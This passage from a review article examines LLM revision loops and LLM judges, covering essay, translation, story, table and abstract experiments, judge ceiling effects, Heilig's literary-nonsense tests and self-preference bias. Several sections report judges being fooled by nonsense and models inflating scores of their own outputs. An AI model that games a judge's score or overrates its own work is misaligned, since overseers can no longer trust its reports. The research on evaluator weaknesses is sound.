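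The judge's history alone doesn't explain all of the results, though. The gap was not significant when a judge with three previous rounds was paired with an author that received only one. If the judge's history were the only cause, that judge should still have been lenient. Perhaps an author with the same history can address the complaints that the judge will check, while an author with less may undo an earlier fix. The difference could also be noise. A better test would score the same drafts with their real history, with another essay's history and with none.

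Shared blind spots could still explain why the essays got worse. An author model may follow a request for more reflection without recognising what the essay loses, even if the same model would notice the loss when reading the essay afresh. On this account, the feedback makes the essay worse, and the judge misses the damage because it sees the history.

This makes a fresh-context judge useful for monitoring a loop, but its agreement with people might not have lasted if its scores had guided the revisions, which they didn't in this experiment. A fresh context also doesn't remove every bias. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a judge that overrated AI stories even with no revision history in its context.

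### Revising literary translations

The largest human evaluation of revision gave more positive results. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had professional translators evaluate more than a million words of literary translation by four models, including GPT-5.2, in seven language directions. The translators compared four or five versions of each passage without knowing which system had produced them. They marked every error and its severity, then rated each version's overall quality from 0 to 100.

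The team tested three methods. In the general method, they just asked the model for a better translation. In the evaluate-first method, they asked it to list the errors before fixing them. In the step-by-step method, they divided the job into research, drafting, refinement and proofreading. The table shows the change from each model's initial translation. Higher error-based scores mean fewer or less serious errors.

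| Model | Measure | General | Evaluate first | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Error-based score | +12.2 | +8.4 | −3.3 |
| | Overall rating | +3.7 | +2.4 | −5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Error-based score | +4.4 | +3.3 | −1.5 |
| | Overall rating | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Error-based score | +7.8 | +1.7 | −4.2 |
| | Overall rating | +3.1 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Error-based score | +5.6 | +5.5 | −7.2 |
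| | Overall rating | +2.0 | +1.5 | −1.7 |

None of these methods used a numerical score to guide the revisions. The evaluate-first method came closest, because the model rated the severity of each error and labelled the passage good, fair or poor. The study therefore shows that models can improve their own prose by revising it, but it doesn't show whether using a score to guide the revisions would also work.

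Self-evaluation made the gains smaller for all four models, though only slightly for GPT-5.2. The models' own lists of errors may have been unreliable. DeepSeek-V3 listed 1,921 errors in translations where a separate judge model found 643. Only 9% of its errors matched the judge's, even when compared just by type. The judge could be wrong too, but a model that lists three times as many errors will probably make some unnecessary changes.

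Tan and colleagues conclude that refinement mainly improves fluency, with smaller gains in style and terminology, but their human error annotation only partly supports this. With the general method, fluency rose by 0.7 to 4.5 points, and style and terminology rose by 3.7 to 6.6. For three of the four models, style and terminology improved more than fluency, and accuracy fell slightly.

Translators directly compared about 100 passages from DeepSeek-V3, in German and Spanish, before and after four rounds of general refinement. Fluency showed the clearest gain.

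| Quality | Preferred initial (%) | Tie (%) | Preferred refined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 2.0 | 21.6 | 76.5 |
| Style and terminology | 4.9 | 29.4 | 65.7 |
| Accuracy | 15.7 | 34.3 | 50.0 |

The preference for the refined version's accuracy came mostly from Spanish, where that version won 37 of the 40 comparisons that weren't ties. In German it won 14 of 27.

DeepSeek-V3 seems to have been rewriting the text in its own style rather than finding and fixing mistakes. Words for which the model had low confidence were no more likely to change than the others. After refinement, the model assigned the text a higher probability when scoring it without the source, but a lower probability as a translation of the source.

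The source text limited how far this rewriting could go. When the team removed the source and asked DeepSeek-V3 to polish the translation alone, the separate judge scored the result 2.0 points higher on fluency but 3.8 points lower on accuracy, even though the prompt told the model to preserve the meaning. A personal essay has no source text to check a revision against, so its content may change more easily.

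### Reviews between science-fiction writers

*LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a system closer to a writers' workshop. Three copies of a model, each with its own persona, wrote science-fiction stories of about 300 words and commented on one another's drafts without scoring them. Each then revised its story without seeing the others' revisions, which was meant to keep the stories from becoming alike. A GPT-4o judge scored the finished stories from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including character depth and world-building, but the writers never received the scores.

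Nine students used the same criteria to rate stories that the small model Llama 3.2 3B had written for 100 prompts. Their average scores ranged from 3.94 to 4.02 across the criteria, and the judge's ranged from 3.96 to 4.04. For individual stories, the correlation between the judge's scores and the students' average was 0.61 to 0.69. The intraclass correlation, which also measures how closely the scores themselves match, was 0.58 to 0.65.

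The nearly identical averages make the judge's agreement with the students look stronger than it was. For 95% of stories, the judge's score was within about 0.3 to 0.4 points of the students' average. But most stories scored close to 4, with a standard deviation of only 0.20 to 0.27, so a judge that gave every story a 4 would also have come close. The correlations are better evidence, and they show moderate agreement about which stories were better.

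The students didn't rate any unrevised stories, so their scores can't show that the reviews helped. The evidence that they did comes from GPT-4o, which gave average scores of 3.40–3.63 to stories written in one attempt and 3.96–4.04 to reviewed ones. The spread of scores also fell from about 1.1 points to 0.3 or less, so much of the gain may have come from avoiding very poor stories.

Li and colleagues also tried more rounds, again with only GPT-4o as judge. Most scores peaked after three rounds, but those for scientific concepts and logic rose slightly until the fourth, then fell. GPT-4o scored each story without seeing the history of the loop. Its scores fell in later rounds, whereas those from GPT-3.5's loop judge had stayed high. This difference fits the idea that seeing the history inflates scores, although the tasks and models also differed.

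### Other recent tests

In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation*, Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues (2026) had small open models write children's stories that illustrate Persian proverbs. A "Writer" produced each story, a "Critic" scored it and explained its faults, and an "Editor" revised it. They report that revision made the stories more creative and more faithful to the proverbs, and that a blind study of people's preferences supported this.

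The same team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a separate judge by comparing its scores with those of three graduate students on 80 stories. Its agreement with their average was 0.74 (where 1 is complete agreement) on how well a story fitted its proverb, but was lowest, at 0.43, on fluency, which the rubric defined as correct grammar and readability. The students also agreed with one another least on fluency, at 0.48, compared with 0.76 or more on every other criterion.

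In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025) used automatic measures and human evaluation to assess how Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o revised documents in batches of edits. As small errors accumulated over successive revisions, a document's meaning drifted from what its writer had intended.

The models tended to add and elaborate, while human editors were more willing to cut, simplify and reorganise. For a document about planning food for a backpacking trip, Gemini suggested a new section on the joys and challenges of cooking outdoors, and a human editor suggested condensing two existing paragraphs. This fits the earlier hypothesis that revisions add more than they remove, though it doesn't show that the additions harm the text. Gooding and colleagues also mention an older system, R3, whose users accepted most suggested revisions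 at first but fewer in later rounds.

### Why the results differ

Revision improved the surface of the text in all of the studies. GPT-3.5's essays kept scoring higher on grammar and punctuation even as their other scores fell, and the translators clearly preferred the refined versions for fluency. The results conflict on whether the rest of the text improves too.

Some of the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. A translation has a source and a proverb story has a moral, so the reviser has something fixed to work towards. A personal essay depends more on its writer's voice. Pan and colleagues gave their top marks for style to essays in which the reader "senses the person behind the words". Their loop also began with a student's own writing, so each revision could replace more of that student's voice. In the other experiments, the translations and stories began as model output,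 so there was no human voice for revision to replace.

Using a score in the loop doesn't seem to determine whether the text improves, since the Persian stories got better with one and GPT-3.5's essays got worse. The details of the feedback may matter more, especially whether it asks for additions and whether the judge receives the history. The number of rounds also matters. The overall human scores for GPT-3.5's essays fell in the fifth round, so a study that stopped after three might have missed the decline.

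The rating method could also affect the result. Pan and colleagues' raters scored one essay at a time, whereas some of the translators chose between two versions, which is a better way to detect small differences. A high win rate can therefore reflect a small improvement. DeepSeek-V3's fluency rose by only 1.6 points in the error annotation, but its refined version won 78 of the 80 fluency comparisons that weren't ties. The raters also looked for different things, since translators marked errors while the students who rated the science-fiction stories were told not to spend time proofreading.

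The clearest decline involved the oldest and weakest model in the essay experiment, and nobody seems to have repeated that experiment with a 2026 model. Stronger models may do better. When Tan and colleagues had a weak model revise a strong model's translations, the translations' automatic score fell by about 10 points, but when a strong model revised a weak model's translations, the score rose by 18 in a single round. The strength of the judge matters too. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), only one of the judges tested, Qwen3.5-27B, rated model-written stories and encyclopedia articles above expert human writing. But a stronger model may still keep adding material when it should stop, as Gooding and colleagues found with models more recent than GPT-4.

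## Revision loops checked by automatic measures or another model

Human raters are expensive, so many experiments on revision loops check the drafts with software instead. It can score thousands of drafts over many rounds, but none of the usual scores measures readability directly.

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference text | Whether a draft gets closer to an accepted version | Whether a different version would read as well or better |
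| An exact rule, such as a word count | Whether the draft follows the rule | Whether following it helps the reader |
| A model trained to estimate fluency | Whether the wording looks more natural | Whether people understand more or keep reading |
| Another language model's opinion | Whether the gain extends beyond the loop's own judge | Whether people agree, since both models may like the same style |
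| The amount of change between drafts | Whether the text has settled | Whether it settled on a better version |

### A model scoring its own translations

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; not the NanoResearch team) measured how far a model's rating of its own work drifts from the work's actual quality. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Gemini model and three small open models, all now several generations old. The models translated Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, wrote sentences from lists of concepts, and solved mathematics problems. In each of up to ten rounds, a model gave feedback on its latest output and revised it, but kept the revision only if it gave the new version a higher score.

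A translation started at 0 and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to −25. In the notation used earlier, the team's bias statistic is

Bias = (1/n) Σ (E[Jᵢ] − Qᵢ)

where E[Jᵢ] is the score that a model is expected to give its own output i, Qᵢ is the true quality of that output, and n is the number of outputs. This is the average of the judge's error B, so a positive bias means that the model overrates itself.

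For most translations, the team estimated true quality with BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference. By that estimate, bias grew over the rounds in all four languages. One graduate student also graded 50 of each model's Yoruba translations from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth.

| Model | Stage | Human score | Model's own score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
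| GPT-4 | Start | −15.0 | −6.92 | 8.06 |
| | After ten rounds | −15.1 | −0.52 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | Start | −17.3 | −8.92 | 9.62 |
| | After ten rounds | −18.3 | −0.72 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Start | −22.2 | −2.61 | 19.6 |
| | After ten rounds | −21.9 | −0.03 | 21.9 |

Gemini's average scores imply a starting bias of about 8.4 instead of the published 9.62, but the increase is large either way. It came mostly from the models' own scores: GPT-4's rose by 6.4 points, while the student's hardly changed. A human score of −15 is equivalent to three major errors in a sentence, so the translations still had plenty to fix. They didn't clearly get worse, because Gemini's one-point drop could be chance with a single rater and 50 sentences.

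One Yoruba sentence shows how this happened. In the reference translation, a researcher says that his team now has 4-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 produced these versions:

| Version | Translation | GPT-4's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | "Currently, we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −10 | −12 |
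| Second revision | "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | 0 | −11 |

GPT-4's final sentence got a perfect score, although it still described four rats instead of four-month-old mice and still had them developing diabetes instead of recovering from it. Most of GPT-4's edits replaced words that were already fine. "At this point" became "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" became "elaborated".

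The judge in this loop saw almost no history that could influence its scores, because each call included only the latest output or feedback. But unlike the fresh-context judge in the essay experiment, its scores determined which revisions were kept, and they increasingly diverged from quality. This suggests that a fresh context doesn't keep a judge's scores reliable once the loop uses them to select revisions.

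The acceptance rule probably caused some of the drift, because keeping only higher-scoring revisions lets random variation push the scores up. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect without any revision. They had each of the three open models write several translations and choose the best one, and the bias of the chosen translation generally grew with the number of candidates. For LLaMA2-7B, it rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

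Random variation can't be the whole explanation. The team also took 100 translations by a separate system and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to reword them without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. After the rewording, BLEURT scores fell, but the models rated the new versions as better, apparently because the wording was their own.

### What did improve

In the same study, Xu and colleagues also found signs that revision improved some qualities of the text. They scored the Yoruba translations with UniEval, a trained metric that estimates several qualities of a text separately. Its estimates of fluency and understandability rose over the rounds for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, even though accuracy did not.

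Fluency and understandability are closer to readability than translation accuracy is, so a reader who doesn't know the source might well find the later versions easier to read. UniEval is a model, so its scores can't establish that anyone did, but the professional translators in Tan and colleagues' study also preferred the fluency of refined translations. This agreement between a metric and human readers, on different models, makes the gain more believable. A loop can therefore make a text read better without making its content more accurate.

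GPT-4 also corrected the content when the team replaced its self-assessment with InstructScore, a feedback model that could see the reference translation. InstructScore reported the place, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. GPT-4 then changed the rats to mice, reversed the direction of the change in diabetes, and finally got the age right, which raised the human score from −11 to −1. BLEURT scores rose steadily for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini with this feedback. GPT-4 could therefore revise well enough when it was shown the right errors, although a working translation system wouldn't have a reference to consult.

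*FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, similarly found that every model tested gave worse results after revising on its own feedback alone. Feedback from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 helped a 3-billion-parameter model but not a 1-billion-parameter one, which apparently couldn't make use of it.

Revision can also raise a text's score while making it harder to read. In the sentence-writing task, Xu and colleagues checked whether each text contained all of about 30 given concepts. GPT-3.5 managed this in about 2% of cases at first and about 20% by the fifth round. But one of GPT-4's published texts is a single 82-word sentence involving a toddler with wet plaster, a priest serving wine and a cupcake at an ice rink. It still lacks "item" and "pull", and adding them to get full marks would make the sentence even less readable.

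### Choosing drafts when the right answer is known

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, used a task with a fixed answer because, with prose, nobody can say for certain whether a judge has kept the best draft. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted a picture of a table into HTML, the code behind web pages. The same model then scored the result from 0 to 100, listed its errors and revised it, seven times in all. A measure called TEDS scored each version's similarity to the correct table from 0 to 1, but the loop did not use those scores.

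Kim ran this on 476 tables from company reports (FinTabNet) and 272 from a wider mix of documents (OmniDocBench), then compared several ways of choosing among the eight versions. The figures are average changes in TEDS from the first version.

| Version chosen | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Highest judge score, earliest if tied | −0.0062 | +0.0072 |
| Highest judge score, latest if tied | −0.0179 | +0.0052 |
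| Random | −0.0143 | +0.0026 |
| Last | −0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Actual best | +0.0186 | +0.0260 |

The loop produced better versions, as the last row shows, but the judge mostly failed to select them. Its choices captured at most 28% of the possible gain on OmniDocBench and were worse than never revising on FinTabNet. Choosing the earliest of the tied versions helped on FinTabNet, but probably because the tables tended to get worse with each round, so any rule that favoured early versions would have helped.

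Ties were a large part of the problem. When two versions of a FinTabNet table differed, the judge gave them the same score 49% of the time, and 42% of the time even when their TEDS scores were at least 0.05 apart. Other judges produced fewer ties, but their rankings weren't reliably better. Kim also tried accepting a revision only if it beat the current version by a set margin. The best margin, 20 points, achieved 44.5% of the possible gain on OmniDocBench, though Kim picked it after seeing the results. On FinTabNet no margin helped, and the strictest ones avoided damage only by rejecting every revision.

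A judge can agree fairly well with a correct measure overall and still be poor at picking the best answer to a particular prompt. Kim cites a study by Eddie Landesberg in which a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with quality across many prompts, but choosing answers by those scores achieved only 21% of the gain available from picking the best answer to each prompt. Having the judge compare answers in pairs raised that to 61%. Pairwise comparison didn't beat random choice in Kim's experiment, so whether it helps depends on the task.

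The judge's comments didn't cause the average decline. When Kim removed them on 99 FinTabNet tables and only asked for an improvement, the average loss was the same. An instruction to improve an already good table was enough to make the model restructure it. In a later run on 476 tables, also without comments, telling the model to keep the existing structure unless the picture clearly contradicted it reduced the number of tables with severe losses from 17 to 4, but didn't raise the average score.

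TEDS is also an imperfect measure of readability. In one example, the judge's feedback was that a section label in an ordinary cell obscured the table's hierarchy, so the model turned the label into a full-width heading. This lowered the TEDS score because the reference table used an ordinary cell, but a person reading the table might have preferred the heading. Kim didn't ask any readers, and says that the results concern the benchmark's objective and not how usable people find the tables.

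These results apply only indirectly to prose, because a table has one reference while a paragraph has many good versions. Still, a judge should find it at least as hard to choose between paragraphs when they differ as little as the tables did and there is no picture to check them against. Starting quality also seems to matter. In Kim's smaller tests with other author models, on 100 tables each, the loop raised a weak model's score by about 0.09 and lowered a strong model's by about 0.06.

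### When the text stops changing

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each, without any score or comments from a judge. Each round started from the latest version, and the prompt asked for clearer, more concise writing with the same technical content.

The edits shrank quickly. At temperature 0, the first revision changed about 6% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that GPT-5.5 returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94% reached such a point at least once, but small changes continued. The average size of an edit in that setting closely followed the curve

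Δₜ ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

where Δₜ is the proportion of the text that changes in the step from version t to version t + 1. The first term shrinks by about 60% each round. The second is a floor of 0.7%, which represents the small variations in wording that never quite stop.

Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared three versions of ten abstracts from the temperature-0 runs and scored them from 1 to 5.

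| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style | Unnecessary change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| After one revision | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| After ten revisions | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Gemini preferred the last version in all ten cases and found no loss of meaning. This is mild evidence that light revision by a recent model improves an abstract. But the abstracts had usually stopped changing by about the third of the ten rounds, so the last version came from a few small edits. The perfect averages also show a ceiling effect, and no person read the abstracts to confirm Gemini's preference.

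Settling isn't evidence of improvement. A text settles when the model stops changing it, which depends as much on how the model tends to edit as on the text. A program that returned every abstract untouched would settle immediately, and so would one that replaced them all with the same sentence. GPT-5.5's prompt also included instructions to leave good sentences alone and avoid swapping synonyms, so the experiment partly measured how well the model followed them.

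*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models repeatedly rewrote one another's texts. Qualities such as positivity and difficulty drifted towards fixed levels. If rewriting pulls texts towards one level of difficulty, it could help readers of a dense report by making it easier, but it could also make a children's story harder for children to read, even though both texts would settle at that level.

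A loop can also get stuck before it has done what the user asked. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models rules that software could check exactly, such as a word count or a list of forbidden words. After each draft, the software reported every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. In failed runs, the model often exactly reproduced an earlier draft that had already failed. When asked for anything from ten fewer words to twenty more, one version of Qwen3 typically left the length unchanged.

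Among the strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, met them all in 17.4%. A current model can therefore be expected to obey a firm word limit, but a word counter can't measure whether the limit makes the text more readable.

Scoring can keep a draft from settling, because the judge can keep giving reasons to revise, as GPT-3.5 did when it rescored an unchanged essay. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping once several successive edits are very small. That would save effort in a loop like theirs, but in a loop driven by comments, the edits might never become that small.

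### Stories for young children

Valdivia and Burelli (2026) tested a more typical scored loop in *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models*. The loop produces stories for a board game in which children aged three to six choose tiles showing a main character, a place, a mood, an object and an activity. A small Writer model, Gemma 2 2B, turns these into a story. An Editor model scores the story and explains its faults, and the Writer tries again.

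Valdivia and Burelli tried five small models as Editor on about 1,000 combinations of tiles. Average scores rose with every Editor, from between 65% and 79% for the first story to between 86% and 91% for the fifth. The first revision usually brought the largest gain. The highest final score came when Gemma 2 2B edited its own stories. This might reflect self-preference, although they think the detailed rubric limited it.

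The experiment can't show whether the stories improved or the Editor scored more generously. From the second story onwards, the Editor's prompt included the previous story and critique, along with the question "Is the new story an improvement over the previous one?" The Editor's instructions therefore changed when the Writer first received feedback, and either change could have raised the score. Having a fresh-context judge score the first and last stories would have helped to separate the two effects.

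The rubric's six items checked whether the story clearly described the chosen elements and a surprise guest and gave them a role, not whether a child would enjoy it. The Writer's prompt asked for simple language, but no rubric item scored it, so a story could get full marks and still be too hard for a three-year-old. Scores from the largest Editor also became more uneven, with the standard deviation rising from 4 points for the second story to 13 for the fifth. Valdivia and Burelli suggest that once a story has a near-perfect score, another attempt may make it worse.

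In the only human check, which was informal, two professional story writers and one of the game's designers found that revision made the stories more coherent and more faithful to the tiles. Their judgment agrees with the rise in scores, at least for what the rubric covers, but the study reports no human ratings and no reactions from children.

### Separating feedback from extra work

A score may rise because the feedback was useful, or just because the author model had more time. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, tested this with seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Each model found a dataset, analysed it and wrote a short paper. A grader scored the project on 26 items, and the author model revised it twice. Every model graded its own work and every other model's.

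The average score rose from 59% to 76%, mostly after the first revision. Part of the increase came from fixing projects that had scored zero, and without those, the average rose from 70% to 80%. About half of the change between rounds was within the grader's noise. Models also scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other graders did, so the results would have looked better if a single model had both revised and graded the projects than if an outside judge had graded them.

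Alexander then let the writers revise without feedback but with the same extra time. Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest case, they averaged 74% according to the other models, compared with 78% with feedback. Feedback therefore helped, but much less than the overall rise suggests. It made no visible difference to whether the code ran and produced a finished paper, an objective check that 79% of final projects passed with feedback and 80% passed without it.

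The benefit also depended on the writing model. Haiku 4.5 gained 46 points from the loop and Opus 5.5 only 3, partly because Opus 5.5 had less to fix. Weaker graders generally didn't improve stronger writers' work. Some obvious errors survived both rounds, and 44% of the final projects named the wrong company as the writing model's developer. The rubric covered a whole research project, so none of these figures measures readability alone, but they show why a before-and-after score is weak evidence of the effect of feedback without a comparison group.

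### Research papers revised for a citation score

APRES, the paper-revising system described earlier, offers better evidence that optimising a machine's score can produce text that people prefer. Its score, predicted citations, is only loosely related to readability, so readers could easily have disliked the revisions. Zhao and colleagues asked people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning to compare 364 original papers with their revised versions. Three people judged each pair without knowing which version was the original.

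The majority preferred the revision in 287 cases (79%), and the vote was unanimous in 174 of those. Only 12 originals won all three votes. The revisions won about 74% of the individual votes. The originals were conference submissions written by researchers, and many were already well written, so improving them is a harder test than improving a model's own first draft.

The restrictions on APRES's edits may have contributed, because they limited how much the model could damage parts that already worked. The instruction that reduced severe losses in Kim's experiment had the same effect.

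The rubric's own contribution is harder to judge. When the Rewriter aimed for greater impact without seeing the rubric, scores on borderline papers rose by 1.24 points, well under half of the full system's gain. But the papers were scored with the same rubric, and a writer who knows the criteria will do better on them. The human comparison didn't include papers revised without the rubric, so it can't show whether readers would notice the difference.

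The raters also did not see any intermediate versions, so their preference for the final paper could reflect either steady improvement or a large early gain followed by a small decline. They chose the paper they judged to be of higher quality, which for a research paper includes how convincing its argument looks as well as how easy it is to read.

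## Tests of what judge models reward

In a revision loop, the author model's habits and the judge model's preferences both shape every draft, so it is hard to tell which caused a change. Researchers can test the judge alone by giving it finished texts and comparing its scores with people's. These tests involve no revision, but they identify the features that raise the judge's scores, which an author model revising for a higher score will tend to add.

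### Stories with full marks

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, by Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, compares 100 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum with 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people and a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. The judge was an open model that had written none of the stories. Neither the people nor the judge was told where a story came from, and the judge scored each quality in a separate call to limit the halo effect.

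The table gives average ratings for eight of the eleven qualities. The last column is the judge's preference for AI stories minus people's preference for them, so a positive figure means the judge favoured AI stories more than people did.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories | Extra preference for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | −0.01 |
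| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | −0.23 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 | +0.17 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | +0.26 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 | +0.32 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 | +0.38 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 | +0.45 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 | +0.55 |

People rated the two groups of stories about equally. Of the eleven qualities, they gave the AI stories significantly higher ratings only on elaboration and authenticity, and no other difference was statistically significant. The judge model scored the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven.

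The results in the last column are more mixed than the strong bias towards AI text that Tutone and colleagues describe. The judge favoured AI stories more than people did on nine of the eleven qualities, but on creativity its preference was about the same size as theirs (0.10 points against 0.11). The creativity preference was statistically significant only for the judge, because its scores hardly varied. The judge's true preference may be larger than measured, because it gave every AI story a 5, the top score, on six of the qualities, including creativity.

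Averages don't show whether the judge and the readers liked the same stories. For the human-written stories, the team measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, and was 0.23 for creativity. For surprise it was 0.01, so the judge's scores were almost unrelated to which stories had surprised people.

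Some of this disagreement probably comes from noise in the average human ratings, since each story had only about 2.2 ratings and readers often disagree about fiction. But the same few readers also rated elaboration, so noise alone is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 0.01.

Most of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the study offered every story in both Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, so anyone who read a translation was rating a person's plot in a model's prose. This could have hidden some of the difference between the groups. The judge's instructions defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality, whereas the human scale ran from poor to excellent. A story can show clear evidence of creativity without being excellent, so the wording may have produced some of the perfect scores.

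### What a ceiling does to a loop

A revision loop compares drafts by their scores, so the scores need to differ. If the judge gives every draft a 5, the result depends entirely on the loop's rules. A loop that requires a higher score keeps the first draft. One that accepts ties keeps the latest draft, even if the last revision made it worse. A loop that stops at a target score of 5 or lower makes no revisions.

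A little random variation makes uninformative scores look informative. Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of giving each of two drafts a 5 and a 10% chance of giving it a 4. The drafts will tie 82% of the time. In the other 18%, the loop will pick a winner by chance and log an improvement or a decline that never happened.

If a revision loop added up the eleven scores from Tutone and colleagues' judge, the six items with perfect scores would not affect the choice between AI drafts. Usefulness, which they defined as how well the story answered the prompt, would have the most room to rise, with an average of 4.07. A loop meant to make stories more creative could therefore raise the total just by making them follow the prompt more closely.

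Full marks are a good reason to stop revising if the rubric covers everything readers care about. If revision continues, the score can't detect further damage, such as the metaphors that GPT-4 piled onto the college essay about happiness.

### Literary nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how far a judge model's preference for literary language extends. He asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of variations on a very plain text out of 10, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Star. The plain text began, "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera."

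Heilig then added words from particular categories, such as body parts, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeated the tests many times. The most extreme versions hardly meant anything. The models gave a high rating to one that included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig found that they consistently preferred nonsense, even with reasoning switched on. He tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, then the newest.

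His work had not been peer reviewed when AFP reported it, and the report gives no average scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. The starting text is also deliberately flat. A person rating literary quality might well prefer something strange to its three bare statements, so a moderate rise in the score would not be worrying. The high ratings for text with almost no meaning are harder to defend.

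Nonsense also changed how the models evaluated arguments, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. This suggests that the problem extends beyond questions about literary style and might also affect rubrics for reports or essays.

After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them. The model could also have learned the phrases from his published work, or "literary experiment" could simply be a sensible description of them. A model that recognises a few known phrases may still overrate new ones, so later tests need new nonsense phrases.

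This looks like the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because unusual words and dense images often indicate skill in ordinary writing but not at this extreme. However, Heilig wrote his variations himself, so his results don't show that an author model in a loop would produce text this extreme.

Henry Shevlin, who works at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and took no part in Heilig's tests, doubted that people are very different. He told AFP that almost every form of intelligence has blind spots and biases. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment on Czech poetry, gives his view some support. For making sense, its readers rated modern poems by human poets at 1.61 and nonsense poems by human poets at 1.71, which was not a significant difference. They thought AI nonsense poems made more sense than either.

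Ordinary readers can evidently find serious poetry as senseless as nonsense. But these readers gave both low marks for sense, which is different from admiring the nonsense. To test Shevlin's point directly, people would need to rate Heilig's sentences on the same scale the models used.

Even if people share the weakness, a revision loop exposes it more. A reader sees a text once, but the loop submits version after version to the same judge and keeps whatever scores well. Shevlin gave a related warning that processes with little human oversight could be "ripe for exploitation", citing journals that use language models to review submissions.

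### Self-preference

The simplest way to look for self-preference is to compare the scores a judge gives its own texts with the scores it gives other texts. This doesn't separate bias from quality, because a model that writes well and judges well should give itself high marks. The comparison needs human ratings or some other standard. In the notation used earlier, where B is the judge's error, self-preference is

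S = (average B for the judge's own texts) − (average B for other texts)

A judge that overrates everything by two points has an S of zero. The last column of the table of story ratings uses the same calculation, but for AI stories in general instead of the judge's own. Tutone and colleagues call their result self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so the term applies only in the broader sense of a judge favouring text like its own.

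For judges that choose between two answers, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a measure based on how often the judge agrees with people:

P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one)

If a judge picked its own answer 90% of the time when people preferred that answer, but picked the other model's answer only 60% of the time when people preferred that one, its bias would be 0.3. A judge with the same error rate in both cases would have a bias of zero, however high that rate was.

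Researchers have proposed three causes of self-preference, and each has different consequences for a loop.

Judge models may favour their own writing partly because they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. The models identified their own summaries more often than chance would predict. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models' preference for their own summaries grew roughly in line with their accuracy. This suggests that recognition contributes to the bias, though training a model to notice its own style might also change how it judges that style.

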